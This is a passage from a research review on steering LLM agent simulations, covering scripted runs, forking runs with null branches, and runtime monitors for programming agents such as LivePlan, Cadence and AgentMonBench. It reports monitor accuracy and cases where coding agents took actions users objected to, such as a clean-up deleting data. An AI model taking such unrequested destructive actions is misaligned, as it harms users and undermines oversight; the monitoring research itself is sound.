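Agents that are told what is supposed to happen may just act it out. In IMPACT, the host's instructions cover the whole evening, from greeting the guests to the garden, dinner, the dancer, the shrine and the final farewells, so it is not a finding that the party follows this order.

Some of the less obvious findings have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues present the gardener's handing out of wreaths as an unanticipated obligation. The task was new to the gardener, whose instructions were to work in the garden and rest, but the host had been instructed to have him offer wreaths to the guests. They also suggest that one servant, evidently Daphnus, became the go-between because the host saw him so often, but Daphnus had already been instructed to receive the guests and report to the host. Some of the six archaeology experts who viewed the simulation found the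 activities limited and lacking the spontaneity of everyday life.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) is a more extreme case. It used Concordia to restage classic psychology experiments, including one in which people do a dull task and then accept money to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. According to cognitive dissonance theory, those who are paid little should come to like the task more, because the payment doesn't justify the lie. The program wrote into each agent's memory that it had agreed to tell the lie and, in the low-pay condition, that it considered $5 a very small amount. The agents built on dissonance theory also had a prompt explaining that people usually rationalise what they have done. The team then kept adjusting the agents until the simulations reproduced the known effects.

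Matyas and colleagues defend the adjusting as part of the method because it reveals conditions that the original theories left out. For example, starting every agent in the same café before the experiment made some agents uncomfortable because of their personalities, which disturbed the results. The team also ran plain agents, with no psychological theory built in, through the same scenes. In one experiment, agents chose between two similarly attractive products. The dissonance agents then raised their rating of the chosen product by an average of 1.18 points on an eight-point scale, and the plain agents raised theirs by 0.20. So the effect came from the agents' reasoning, which the team had also designed, and not from the fixed scenes alone.

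Fixing the order of events does little harm to questions that the order leaves open. Real hosts know what comes after the garden, and real experimenters follow a protocol. IMPACT can show who has to wait for whom when a household tries to carry out a planned dinner, but not that a real Pompeian dinner would have ended at the shrine. The servants and the dancer did most of the waiting. The host waited only for news that his guests had arrived, for a total of 60 minutes over the five runs. The instructions influenced these waiting times but did not specify them. To leave as many questions open as possible, a designer should give the sequence only to agents whose real counterparts would know it, which is also in the spirit of the Minimal-Control principle.

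### What design prevents and what it leaves

The 22 failed GPTeam runs give an idea of how much this approach could achieve. Nobody has rerun them with these mechanisms, so the table describes their expected effects.

| Failure | Runs | Remedy by design | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in charge makes no announcement | 8 | Its milestone stays open until it has made the announcement | Agents waiting to hear it may go on waiting |
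| Endless deliberation | 7 | The game master asks for a yes or a no | The agent may not have been ready to decide |
| Impossible actions | 3 | The game master refuses them | Errors in whatever the language model has to judge |
| Forgotten promises | 2 | Each agent gets a record of its own promises | Agents may still break them |
| Drifting off task | 2 | Milestones tie activities to a goal | Irrelevant talk that breaks no rule |

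This approach succeeds most clearly with impossible actions, but they account for only three of the 22 runs. The missing announcement is harder to handle than it looks. In IMPACT currently, an agent waiting for an invitation keeps waiting, and a student waiting for homework is in much the same position. If Robin wrongly believed that he had made his announcement, the class would still be stuck. The designer would have to let the students ask him, and holistic reflection can make the same fix.

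When an agent deliberates endlessly, Concordia's game master can ask it a question with a fixed set of answers. Asking "Will you go to the prom with Bob, yes or no?" ends the deliberation, but it also forces a decision that a hesitant student might never have made.

Drift is the hardest problem to prevent by design. A game master would normally allow a conversation about a bird, since people do talk about birds. Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that runs might stray from their intended topic, and planned to add "keyframes", which would make agents' actions consistent with key events still to come. Keyframes would probably keep the class on its homework, but only by making the students act towards events the designer had already chosen.

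Design can also introduce mistakes. The guests in IMPACT wait in the reception room until their host appears, but one of the archaeologists pointed out that a Roman reception room was where the host socialised, not a waiting room. Unlike a bad nudge, which spoils one run, a mistake like this affects every run, and rerunning the same design would never reveal it.

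## Fourth position: intervene only with an untouched run for comparison

A researcher with a stalled class can both nudge it and leave it alone. The researcher saves the simulation and continues it from the same point in two branches, one with the nudge and one without.

The fourth position allows an intervention if the researcher declares it, logs it and compares the result with a branch that did not receive it. Declaring the intervention before seeing the outcome keeps the researcher from trying several remarks and reporting only the one that worked. The log lets readers check what the agents were told and when. The comparison, which Ma and colleagues lacked for their automatic nudges, lets the researcher estimate what the intervention changed.

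An ordinary log contains only the outcome of the action taken. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), a study of when to intervene in a single agent's work, obtains the missing outcomes by replaying the agent to a chosen moment, checking that each step matches the original, and then trying each option: let the agent continue, intervene, or quit. In one case, the agent fails if it continues, but handing over the task succeeds. In another, both fail, so the best choice is to quit. A monitor that detects only that the agent is failing can't distinguish these cases.

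### How SocioVerse2 forks a run

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, apply the same idea to whole populations. Their platform treats behaviour as a function of population and environment:

*B* = *f*(*P*, *E*)

Here *P* is the population of agents and *E* is everything outside them that affects what they do, such as places, news and messages. The function *f* turns what an agent observes into an action, usually by prompting a language model, and *B* is the resulting behaviour, which changes *E* for the next step.

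An intervention has two parts, a fork step *k* and an operation on the environment. Comparing a run with and without it works like this:

1. During the original run, the program records every agent's action at every step.
2. The researcher declares the intervention in the environment file. It can be an event that changes some quantity in the physical world, or a broadcast with a message, an audience and a duration.
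3. The program recreates the same population and the same starting environment.
4. For each step before *k*, it reads the stored actions instead of calling the language model. It applies them to the environment and copies them into the agents' memories.
5. At step *k*, it applies the operation before any agent observes the environment. From then on, the model decides as usual.
6. A control branch goes through the same replay and continues without the operation.

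If *Y* is the quantity of interest, the estimated effect at step *t* is

Δₜ = *Y*(*E*′ₜ) − *Y*(*E*ₜ),

where *E*′ₜ is the environment in the branch with the intervention and *E*ₜ the one in the control branch. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a media campaign starts at step 5 of an eight-step simulation of public opinion. Both branches reproduce everything up to step 4, and the model makes new decisions only for steps 5 to 8.

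SocioVerse2's interventions cannot make an agent speak. In the sample classroom, the closest option to a nudge would be a notice from the dean telling everyone in the room that assignment 1 is ready. This is arguably an improvement, because the intervention does not dictate Robin's behaviour.

Replay works well partly because the agents have simple memories. By default, each remembers only its own last eight actions, which the program can rebuild from the record. A GPTeam agent also stores what it has heard from others and a score for how important each event was, so a fork would have to restore those too. *WhatIf* (2026), a simulator for exploring policies, saves the exact state after every round, including the agents' prompt histories, and starts its forks from these saved states.

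The world must also respond to the replayed actions as it did the first time. Concordia's game master might not, because a language model may rule differently when it judges the same attempt again. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying the recorded rulings too, so the model doesn't have to produce the same text twice.

### Moving 15% of Chicago

One of Zhang and colleagues' seven case studies simulates the MeToo movement on a platform like Twitter, with a language model playing 300 of the 1,000 users. The three interventions were showing users opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, and opening public spaces for discussion. All three made users' posts less similar to what they had been reading, and the discussion spaces did so with the least toxicity. Zhang and colleagues take these results from an earlier study and give no figures for them.

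They do report numbers for their simulation of residential segregation in Chicago. The simulation has 19,235 agents, weighted to represent 2.65 million residents in 781 census tracts, and at each step a household stays or moves. Before the first step, the researchers moved 15% of the households at random. They then checked whether segregation returned over 15 steps, and repeated this five times with different random moves. The table gives the dissimilarity index, which is 0 when two groups are spread evenly over the city and 1 when they share no tract.

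| Groups | After the random moves | After 15 steps | 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| Asian and White | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The gap between the city's Black and White residents narrowed by about half. By then the number of households moving at each step had fallen from about 1,050 to 250, so the remaining gap was closing slowly, if at all.

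Zhang and colleagues report no run that starts from the real 2010 city without the random moves, so it is unclear how far the disturbed city recovered. If an undisturbed simulated city stayed at 0.835, then half of the disturbance remained after 15 steps. If it drifted down to 0.78 by itself, then the disturbed city had recovered completely, and 0.78 is where these simulated households tend to settle.

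A second experiment, on 218 of the tracts, does have a matched control. When the researchers removed racial information from the agents' prompts, the index for Black and White residents fell by 0.033, but it rose by 0.110 in the control. The agents' knowledge of race therefore drove the return to segregation. This experiment changed how the agents decided from the first step onward, so Zhang and colleagues class it as a new version of the study rather than a branch.

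### Using pairs of runs to test causes

Branches can also show what causes what inside a simulation. If agents who meet often also coordinate well, the log doesn't show whether meeting leads to coordination or coordination leads to meeting. In *CAMO*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes causes for a group outcome, checks them against the logs, and runs experiments when the logs don't show which is the cause and which is the effect.

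Each experiment is a pair of runs that start from the same state. The system might give agents many opportunities to meet in one run and few in the other. It keeps the agents' prompts and the rest of the simulation the same, including the random seeds (the numbers from which a program generates its random choices) for the environment and the order in which agents act. If the outcome changes consistently across several configurations, the system marks the link as confirmed. The system chooses the setting in both runs, so neither is strictly untouched.

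Yu and colleagues tested how much these experiments helped in a simulated food delivery service whose true causes they had built in. Without the experiments, the number of wrong, missing or undirected links in the causal graph rose from 5 to 10, and the number of irrelevant factors rose from 1 to 3. The system found the direct causes just as well without them. This comparison used one simulation and one model, GPT-5 mini, but it suggests that the experiments mostly help rule out false causes.

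For simulations with no known causal graph, including Smallville, the team made a fixed pool of 12 possible interventions for each outcome. Many were placebos, such as a tiny change or a switch with no bearing on the outcome. The team ran each intervention with several seeds and compared the results with runs that had no intervention. In Smallville, where the outcome was coordination, three of CAMO's top five suggestions worked on average, compared with two for the best alternative methods.

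Placebos would be useful for nudges too. In one branch Robin could announce assignment 1 at minute 4, and in another he could remark on the weather. If the students start working on their homework in both branches, the interruption matters more than what he says.

### A control room with a record of every command

Branching is of little use without an exact record of what the operator did. *GOD* (short for Govern, Observe, and Direct; Luo and Guan, 2026) describes a control room for agent populations that keeps such a record. The operator sees the agents on a map and has two commands.

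ASK puts a question to one agent, a group or the whole town without changing the environment. An early question could still influence later answers, because an agent's answer draws on recent questions. INTERVENE changes the next step. It can send agents to a place, announce an event such as a volcanic eruption, or add an instruction to the next prompt of selected agents. The program stores every command with its target, wording, result and time, and displays it beside the matching step of the replay.

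Luo and Guan tested the system with 22 agents on a map of the Peking University campus. They completed 14 runs with interventions, which covered ten scenarios and repeated four of them. They also completed a separate run without an event. In each intervention run, they interviewed five agents, announced an event such as an earthquake warning or a diplomatic visit, and let two steps pass. After a second round of interviews, they ordered some agents to a location, ran one more step, and asked three of them why they were there.

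- The record showed the commanded destination for 78 of 84 targeted agents. The other six had orders to go to a gymnasium that the program could not find a route to.
- Traces of the event appeared in 212 of 308 cases, where a case is one agent in one run.
- In the four scenarios that Luo and Guan ran twice, the agents' final locations had a mean Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical, as they were for three of the four pairs.

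These checks mainly show that commands reach the simulation and leave a record. An agent passes the destination check if the location is its current target, even if it has not arrived. A trace is a keyword in the agent's record or interview answer, so an agent who mentions the volcano but doesn't change its behavior counts the same as one who flees. Six staff members received a private notice that the log marked as accepted, but no trace of it appeared in the next two steps.

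The divergence of 0.011 is weak evidence that runs are repeatable. The scenarios lasted only three steps, and in the last one the operator ordered an average of six agents per run to a particular place. The measure also ignores what the agents said to one another. GOD declares and logs its interventions, but the run without an event was a separate run rather than a fork, so the tests cannot show what any agent would have done if the operator had not intervened.

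The record did help expose a fault. The program had treated some announcements as orders to move, because the Chinese character for "arrive" also occurs in the words for "receive" and "visit". Luo and Guan corrected this and repeated the six affected runs.

### Is every difference due to the intervention?

Zhang and colleagues write that the difference between their branches is "attributable to δ alone", where δ is the intervention, because both branches have the same population, decision function, seed and history. This would be enough if the same input always produced the same output, as it does in Interphyre, the physics simulator that *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes. After a restore in Interphyre, an unmodified branch repeats the original exactly, so any divergence in the modified branch must come from the modification.

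Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely words, and at zero they always choose the most likely one. The Chicago simulation ran at 0.7. If Luffy is about equally likely to start his homework or go to the cafe, two branches can diverge at his next turn without any intervention. Sharing a seed doesn't prevent this because, as *Bias Cascade* (2026) points out, paired seeds fix only the environment's initial randomness, and the model still samples independently in each branch.

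Setting the temperature to zero reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider's server processes requests in batches, and that the size of a batch can slightly alter the calculation, so the same prompt can get a different answer depending on how busy the server is. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, at temperatures above zero, such numerical variation matters most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, where an agent could easily choose differently, and hardly at all for near-certain ones.

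A researcher who runs the model locally can also reuse the same random draws for both branches, which *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does for single agents. This is harder in a population. Epidemic modellers have long tried to match random numbers across scenarios, and *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how the match breaks down after the first difference. If Olivia asks one extra question, she uses up draws that would have gone to Luffy, and everyone after her gets different ones. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) fixes this by tying each draw to a specific event, such as one agent contacting another at a given time. It is less clear what to tie the draws to once two conversations contain different sentences.

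### Null branches

It is more practical to measure the effect of chance than to try to eliminate it. A null branch continues the run from a saved point without changing anything. Several null branches from the same point show how far the run can diverge by itself, and the researcher compares them with several branches that received the intervention.

Suppose that Robin has said nothing by minute 4. The researcher forks the class ten times, has Robin announce assignment 1 in five branches, and counts how many of the three students submit it by minute 15. These numbers are invented:

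| | Students who submit, by branch | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the announcement | 3, 2, 3, 1, 3 | 2.4 |
| Null branches | 0, 0, 3, 0, 2 | 1.0 |

In two null branches, Robin remembered the assignment on his own. The estimated effect is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 students. A researcher with a single pair of branches could have found anything from three more students to two fewer.

Each branch counts as one observation, because the students in it influence each other. *Bias Cascade* also treats the whole group as one unit in its experiments, and measures the effect as a difference between averages. The example therefore has five observations on each side, not fifteen, and five is probably too few for a firm conclusion. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that small differences can grow as agents respond to each other, so the researcher should also compare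 the null branches at the same minute as the others.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports something close to a set of null branches. The team ran a simulation of one million agents five times with the same seed, so any remaining spread came from the language model. In a separate test with a billion agents and no live language model, random choices about who spoke in each round changed the totals by less than a ten-thousandth. Chance largely averages out in a population that large, but not with three students.

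Null branches can't fix every comparison. Ten branches from minute 4 show only how this class reacts at minute 4. Another class might react differently, so a general claim needs forks from several runs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* warns that a fork does not by itself prove causation, and asks researchers to declare their repeats and any confounding factors. Zhang and colleagues add that such comparisons hold only inside the simulation, and claims about real societies need outside evidence.

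The untouched branches can also be uninformative. If Robin stays silent in all of them, nobody submits anything, and whatever the students do about the assignment in the nudged branches correctly counts as an effect of the nudge. But this comparison doesn't show whether a class behaves differently after an inserted announcement than after a real one. To find out, the researcher would have to compare the nudged branches with runs in which Robin made the announcement himself.

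### What branching costs

Replayed steps need no calls to the model, so the number of new calls depends on how much of the run is left at the fork. A full Chicago run takes about 275,000 calls for 15 steps. Ten branches from step 6 would add 100 steps, or roughly 1.8 million calls, compared with 2.75 million for ten full runs. A small simulation needs only modest compute. Ten branches of a GPTeam class from minute 4 to minute 25 take three and a half hours if run one after another, and less if run in parallel.

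The compute required rises quickly when a run needs many nudges, because each one would require its own set of branches. To reduce it, a researcher can end the branches at the next deadline instead of the end of the run, or test only a random sample of the nudges. Another option is to branch only during development. *Calibration Is Not Control* does this, and its finished controller works without branching. Similarly, a team could use branches to find which kinds of nudge have few side effects, and then use only those kinds in later runs.

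### When a run cannot be copied

Some runs have no usable saved state, and others involve people outside the simulation. A researcher could copy the memory files of the agents in the AI Village but not the charities they write to, so a second branch would send those charities a second set of messages. For field studies, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* suggests building a digital version of the observed situation, forking that, and labelling the result as coming from the digital version. The quality of the comparison then depends on how well the digital version matches the observed situation.

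A simpler alternative is to run the whole simulation many times with and without the intervention. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 days, with identical parameters and different seeds. The repetition served to separate stable patterns from chance, and the runs did not test an intervention. Whole runs usually vary more than branches because their histories differ from the start, so this method tends to need more runs than branching does.

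If even that is impractical, the monitor can withhold some nudges at random. Each time it detects a stall, it randomly chooses whether to nudge the run or wait until the next deadline, then logs the result. Over many stalls, the two groups become comparable without anyone copying a run, although an early nudge may still affect what happens at a later stall. The stalls without a nudge also show how often a run recovers by itself after the monitor detects a stall.

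## Can a monitor tell a failure from an unexpected result?

In one untouched GPTeam run, all the students planned a holiday instead of finishing school. Ma and colleagues accept that this behaviour was emergent, but they count the run as a failure because the holiday did not serve the simulation's aims. That is reasonable for a study of late homework, but a researcher studying when students give up on a course might have treated the same conversation as the main result. The log would be identical in both cases, so a monitor cannot classify the holiday without information about the run's purpose.

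The same conversation can still have different causes. The students may never have heard about the assignment, the memory system may have failed to retrieve it, or they may have known about it and preferred the beach. The holiday would be a response to the late policy only in the last case.

A program that saves each agent's prompts can often separate these cases. The record would show whether the assignment was in the prompt when somebody first proposed a holiday. The same check works for a prom student who says yes to two people. If the first promise was in the prompt, the second looks like a choice, and if it was missing, the memory system failed. (A model can overlook a line in its prompt, so the check isn't perfect.)

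A monitor can find many failures by comparing events with the rules. Of the 22 untouched runs that failed, 13 involved a missing announcement, an impossible action or a forgotten promise, and this comparison can find most of them. The dispute over whether a monitor can tell a failure from an unexpected result is mainly about the other nine, in which agents deliberated endlessly or drifted off task.

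The harm done by a wrong verdict depends on how the researcher acts on it. A nudge based on a false alarm can cut short the behaviour the researcher hoped to see, so nudging requires a monitor that is both fast and accurate. Researchers who never intervene can classify departures afterwards from the whole log, and need a live verdict only to end a failed run early. Building order into the simulated world can shift the judgment to the agents, as in the Pompeii dinner party, where each agent had to judge whether its own milestone was complete. If the researcher intervenes in only one branch of a run, a false alarm wastes computing time, but the untouched branch still shows what the agents would have done. Branching doesn't help when the monitor misses a failure, because the researcher doesn't know to open a branch.

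### Three errors in AgentDynEx

Because AgentDynEx tracked milestones in strict order, it nudged the friends to choose a destination while they were settling their trip budget. With a partial order, it would not have needed to nudge them until the budget talks also stalled. However, the monitor would then have to decide whether a remark belongs to any of several milestones, which makes it more likely to mistake a wandering conversation for progress. A deadline for reaching at least one of those milestones would limit this.

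The five redundant nudges in the case studies were a different kind of error. The monitor was right that nothing had changed and only needed to wait for an answer. A cooling-off period would probably have prevented the repeats, but it would also delay the response to any new problem, such as a student leaving for a portal that doesn't exist. It should cover only the problem the last nudge addressed.

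If such a pause had removed all five, only the 12 nudges that Ma and colleagues judged useful would have remained. That still wouldn't show that the monitor was accurate, because nobody counted the problems it missed.

The monitor missed slow drift, and neither a partial order nor a cooling-off period would have helped. Deadlines on the milestones might have caught it. But a run may be slow because the agents are doing something interesting, so a missed deadline is a better reason to look at the run than to nudge it.

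Ma and colleagues conclude that people are better than language models at detecting trouble. Their evidence is that manually nudged runs reached more milestones, but the number of milestones also depends on what the operator did after noticing a problem. They did not ask people and the model to judge the same moments.

### Monitors for programming agents

Researchers have measured monitors more thoroughly on programming agents. The agent receives a bug report from a real software project and edits the code, and tests then check whether the repair works. A monitor watches the agent's steps and sends advice when it detects trouble.

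Liu and colleagues built Graphectory, a graph-based monitor that looks for skipped stages, loops and long stretches in one stage. They took 153 tasks on which an agent had run into such trouble, ran the unmonitored agent three more times on each, and kept only the 86 tasks where the trouble occurred at least twice. In the other 67 (44%), the trouble mostly went away without intervention. A monitor that had intervened on those tasks would have been credited with recoveries that were due to chance.

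On the 86 remaining tasks, monitoring raised the share solved from 11.8% to 35.3% with DeepSeek-R1, from 8.7% to 21.7% with DeepSeek-V3, and from 10.9% to 17.8% with Devstral. The groups are small (17, 23 and 46 tasks), and the scoring favours the monitor because an unmonitored task counted as solved only if all its repeat runs solved it. An agent that solves a task half the time will solve it twice in a row only a quarter of the time, so a single monitored run would look better even if the monitor did nothing.

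The same study suggests that odd behaviour shouldn't be treated as failure. In 4,000 logs, inefficient habits such as reopening the same file were common in successful runs too. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models, solved more tasks and also showed more of these habits. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, none of the patterns their program had flagged during the testing stage were actually inefficient. Other cases were clearly inefficient, such as an agent that tried to edit the same file 183 times until it reached its cost limit.

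### Separating the judge from the adviser

A model that has to both find problems and give advice may be biased toward finding problems. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) therefore split the two jobs in their LivePlan system, described in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. Fixed rules check every step, and a stronger language model reads the recent steps and suggests what to do next only when a rule fires.

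LivePlan blocks an action only for serious faults, such as submitting a repair without testing it. If the agent spends too long in one stage, LivePlan lets it continue but gives it advice. The limit is seven steps. In unmonitored runs, the agent's longest stretch in one stage averaged 5.64 steps when it solved the task and 7.61 when it did not. Those averages are close, so a limit between them will flag some runs that would have succeeded.

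When the agent ran on MiniMax-M2.5, LivePlan called its adviser on 83.3% of tasks, although the agent solved 52.5% of all tasks without a monitor. At least two thirds of the tasks the agent could solve alone must therefore have triggered advice. LivePlan detects failure poorly by this measure, but it improved results because its advice rarely did harm.

Across three agents, LivePlan fixed 92 tasks that had failed without monitoring and caused 11 that had succeeded to fail. A model that inspected the run every five steps, with no rules, fixed 99 and caused 44 to fail.

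False alarms from the periodic model explain some of these losses. In one run, the agent had just opened the code containing the bug when the model wrongly judged that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The model suggested a repair five steps later, but by then the agent had decided to stop.

But false alarms are probably not the main explanation. When the team kept LivePlan's rules but replaced the tailored advice with standard messages, it also lost 44 tasks, so the quality of the advice matters as well as the detection. Chance matters too. The published success rates imply that the unmonitored agents solved about 230 tasks in the main comparison, but only 187 tasks were solved in both of two repeated runs. If the main run was one of those two, running the agents again without a monitor would have lost a little over 40 successes, about as many as the periodic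 model lost. Liu and colleagues recommend repeated paired runs for measuring an intervention, which is the same remedy as null branches.

### What the rules miss

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests LivePlan on a different programming agent and finds that it misses many failures. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and in 35 of those no rule ever fired. In these cases the agent had repaired the wrong piece of code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem, but it went through the expected stages in the expected order, so the rules did not detect the errors. The simulated discussion section that turned discrete mathematics into quantum mechanics similarly reached all its milestones and was still wrong.

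Their own monitor, also called Cadence, has a language model periodically read the agent's recent steps. If the agent is on course or has made only a minor mistake, the model adds advice for later. If the agent is in serious trouble, the monitor discards the agent's proposed action and makes it try again.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in each study. The first three rows use a harder set of tasks than the last two, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

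| Programming agent and model | No monitor | Rules, standard messages | Model every 5 steps | LivePlan | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 | not tested |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 | not tested |
| SWE-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 | not tested |
| mini-swe-agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 26.7 | 42.3 |
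| Moatless, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 25.7 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 39.7 |

LivePlan beats the periodic model in every row except mini-swe-agent's. Wang and colleagues point out that mini-swe-agent acts through free-form shell commands, which are hard to match to predefined stages, whereas Moatless has 11 tools with clearly defined functions. On Moatless, Cadence's lead over LivePlan is not statistically significant. Rules work better when the agent's actions are easy to classify, so a monitor for simulated conversation will have to rely more on a model.

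### How often to inspect

Wang and colleagues also varied how often a model inspects the run. They divided the 300 tasks into 145 that an unmonitored agent had solved and 155 that it had not. In the unsolved group, the success rate was 23.9% with inspections every three steps and 14.2% with inspections every 15. In the solved group, it was at least 88.3% at every interval, and less frequent inspection used a third fewer tokens. Frequent inspection therefore helped on the tasks the unmonitored agent had failed and mostly added token use on the others, but there is no way to know which group a task belongs to before the run.

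Cadence adjusts its inspection interval as it runs. It first inspects after five steps, then lengthens the interval by two steps after each healthy verdict, up to 20, and resets it to five after a serious one.

| Schedule, with the same two kinds of intervention | Tasks solved | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
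| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |

Agents solved about as many tasks under the adaptive schedule as with inspections every five steps, with roughly a quarter fewer inspections. They solved slightly more with inspections every three steps, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Adapting the schedule therefore mainly saves money, so a researcher with a small simulation may reasonably prefer to inspect often.

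A monitor that inspects agents frequently needs a sensible unit for the time between inspections. After a serious verdict, Cadence gives the agent five steps before inspecting it again. AgentDynEx waits 60 seconds between checks, which was sometimes too short for the agents to respond at all. Steps can also be a poor unit, because an agent may do a lot in one step. Moatless can make several tool calls in a step, so in 23 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the task ended before the first inspection.

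The delay from monitoring is a smaller problem. LivePlan's rules take a few milliseconds, and its adviser added about 6 to 40 seconds, depending on the models, at a cost of one to six cents per task. In AgentDynEx, the next check comes half a minute after a problem starts, on average, and the model then needs time to read the log. That delay matters little in a 25-minute run unless an agent says something in the meantime that the others will remember.

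LivePlan's cooling period would not have prevented AgentDynEx's redundant nudges. To save money, it stops the system from calling the adviser again within five steps, but the rules can still trigger a standard message during that time.

### Finding the decisions that matter

A monitor that flags unusual decisions for human review doesn't have to decide whether they are failures. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests this narrower task with a benchmark called AgentMonBench. Its most relevant part uses 100 real sessions in which a user worked with a programming agent and later objected to something it had done. For example, an agent's clean-up might delete data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees the session only up to the objection and must identify the decision the user objected to.

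Eight models did this with limited success. Their descriptions of the decision scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for agreement with the reference, even though the prompt stated that every session contained such a decision. Organising the log into a graph of requests, actions and responses improved the score for seven of the eight models, but the best score was still only 0.52. Most of the models ran with reasoning off and the rest with it set to low, so these scores may understate their ability.

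In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not, and asked three of the models to tell them apart.

| Model | Log format | Sessions correctly flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Graph | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Graph | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
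| GLM-5.3 | Graph | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found most of the important sessions by flagging almost every session. GLM-5.3 was the most selective, but it missed nearly half of the important ones. As a rough calculation, suppose a monitor checks a simulation run 25 times and something deserves attention at five of those checks. With GLM-5.3's better rates, it would raise about three correct alarms and three false ones. With Luna's, it would raise about five correct alarms and 17 false ones. A person who only has to glance at the log can tolerate the false alarms, but a system that nudges after every alarm would constantly disturb the run.

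Long logs make the job harder. Averaged over the same three models, the monitor cited the right piece of evidence in 66.7% of sessions in the shortest third of the original logs and 42.2% in the longest third. A monitor for a 15-day simulation would have to read far more text.

### From bug fixing to a simulated class

Some lessons should carry over to simulations. A designer can use fixed rules for events that are easy to recognise, keep the judge separate from the adviser, and save the strongest response for the clearest faults. The accuracy figures are less useful because some faults are easier to detect in a simulation and others are harder. A professor who never announces the homework is much easier to spot than a wrong bug diagnosis, but a simulation gives the monitor less evidence than a bug report does for deciding whether a conversation is irrelevant.

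Programming agents differ from simulated ones mainly in having tests. If an agent takes a strange route and the tests pass, everyone can agree the route was acceptable. The nearest equivalent in a simulation is counting milestones, and by that standard the class on holiday fails every time. A designer who tuned a monitor to raise milestone scores would probably get one that treats surprises as faults.

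A monitor can recognise failure more easily when there is an objective standard. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reproduce published AI research and try to improve on it, with a monitor meant to separate "productive exploration from pathological repetition". One warning sign is that an agent keeps changing its software set-up without getting any further. The paper gives no figures for how often the monitor is right, but one can at least check whether the software eventually runs. There is no such test for seven simulated prom students who are still discussing partners after 20 minutes. They may be stuck, or they may be behaving as real teenagers would.

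The gains from monitoring may not carry over to simulations either, because some depend on interventions that would be far too strong there. Wang and colleagues identified 112 solved tasks in which Cadence corrected a mistake that would probably have made the agent fail. In 88 of them, the decisive step was to discard the agent's action before it took effect. Discarding Luffy's action whenever he proposed a holiday would keep the class on its homework, but there would then be no reason to simulate him. The gains are also smaller for better agents: Cadence added 25 percentage points for an agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fewer than five for one on GPT-5-mini.

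### A test with blind labels

Researchers could measure detection directly in simulations, without nudging any agents. They would need a set of departures from the plan, each labelled as a failure or an unexpected result by people who don't know how it turned out.

1. Run a population many times without intervening, and save the complete record, including the agents' prompts.
2. Mark each departure from the declared milestones and rules, and cut a copy of the log at that point. Add some copies from moments when nothing unusual was happening.
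3. Give the cut logs and the research question to one group of people, who label each moment as a breakdown, a development worth following, or unclear.
4. Show the full runs to a second group, who judge which departures led to something valuable.
5. Give the monitors the same cut logs as the first group, and compare their verdicts with both sets of labels.

The two most important error rates are the share of real breakdowns a monitor misses and the share of valuable departures it mislabels as breakdowns. If the second rate is near one half, fifty valuable departures would be enough to estimate it to within about 14 percentage points either way. Of the 28 untouched GPTeam runs, 16 showed a notable dynamic. Even on the generous assumption that each of those 16 counts as a valuable departure, collecting fifty would take about 90 runs, or about 37 hours of running time.

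AgentMonBench comes close to this design, since it hides the user's objection from the monitor. But its human reviewers saw the objection when they checked the labels, so they knew which decisions had caused trouble. People who label a simulation should not know the outcomes, because hindsight can make a lucky departure look promising from the start.

Agreement between labellers would not be enough. In the Cadence study, two experts agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94) on which solved tasks had needed the monitor's correction. Yet the unmonitored agent had solved 22 of those 112 tasks, perhaps because it never made the same mistake. So the test also needs the second group, who see what followed.

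If people who know the research question disagree about whether the holiday is a breakdown, it is not the monitor's fault for getting it wrong. The researcher would have to state more precisely, before the run, what the students may do instead of their homework.

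## How far does a small intervention spread?

The second point of dispute is whether an intervention that looks small also has a small effect. Ma and colleagues instruct AgentDynEx to choose the least disruptive repair, which in practice means one remark or one move. Suppose the monitor is right that the class has stalled, and AgentDynEx has Professor Robin say one sentence. Defenders of non-intervention worry about what happens next. The students might forget the sentence within minutes, or it might determine who works with whom for the rest of the run.

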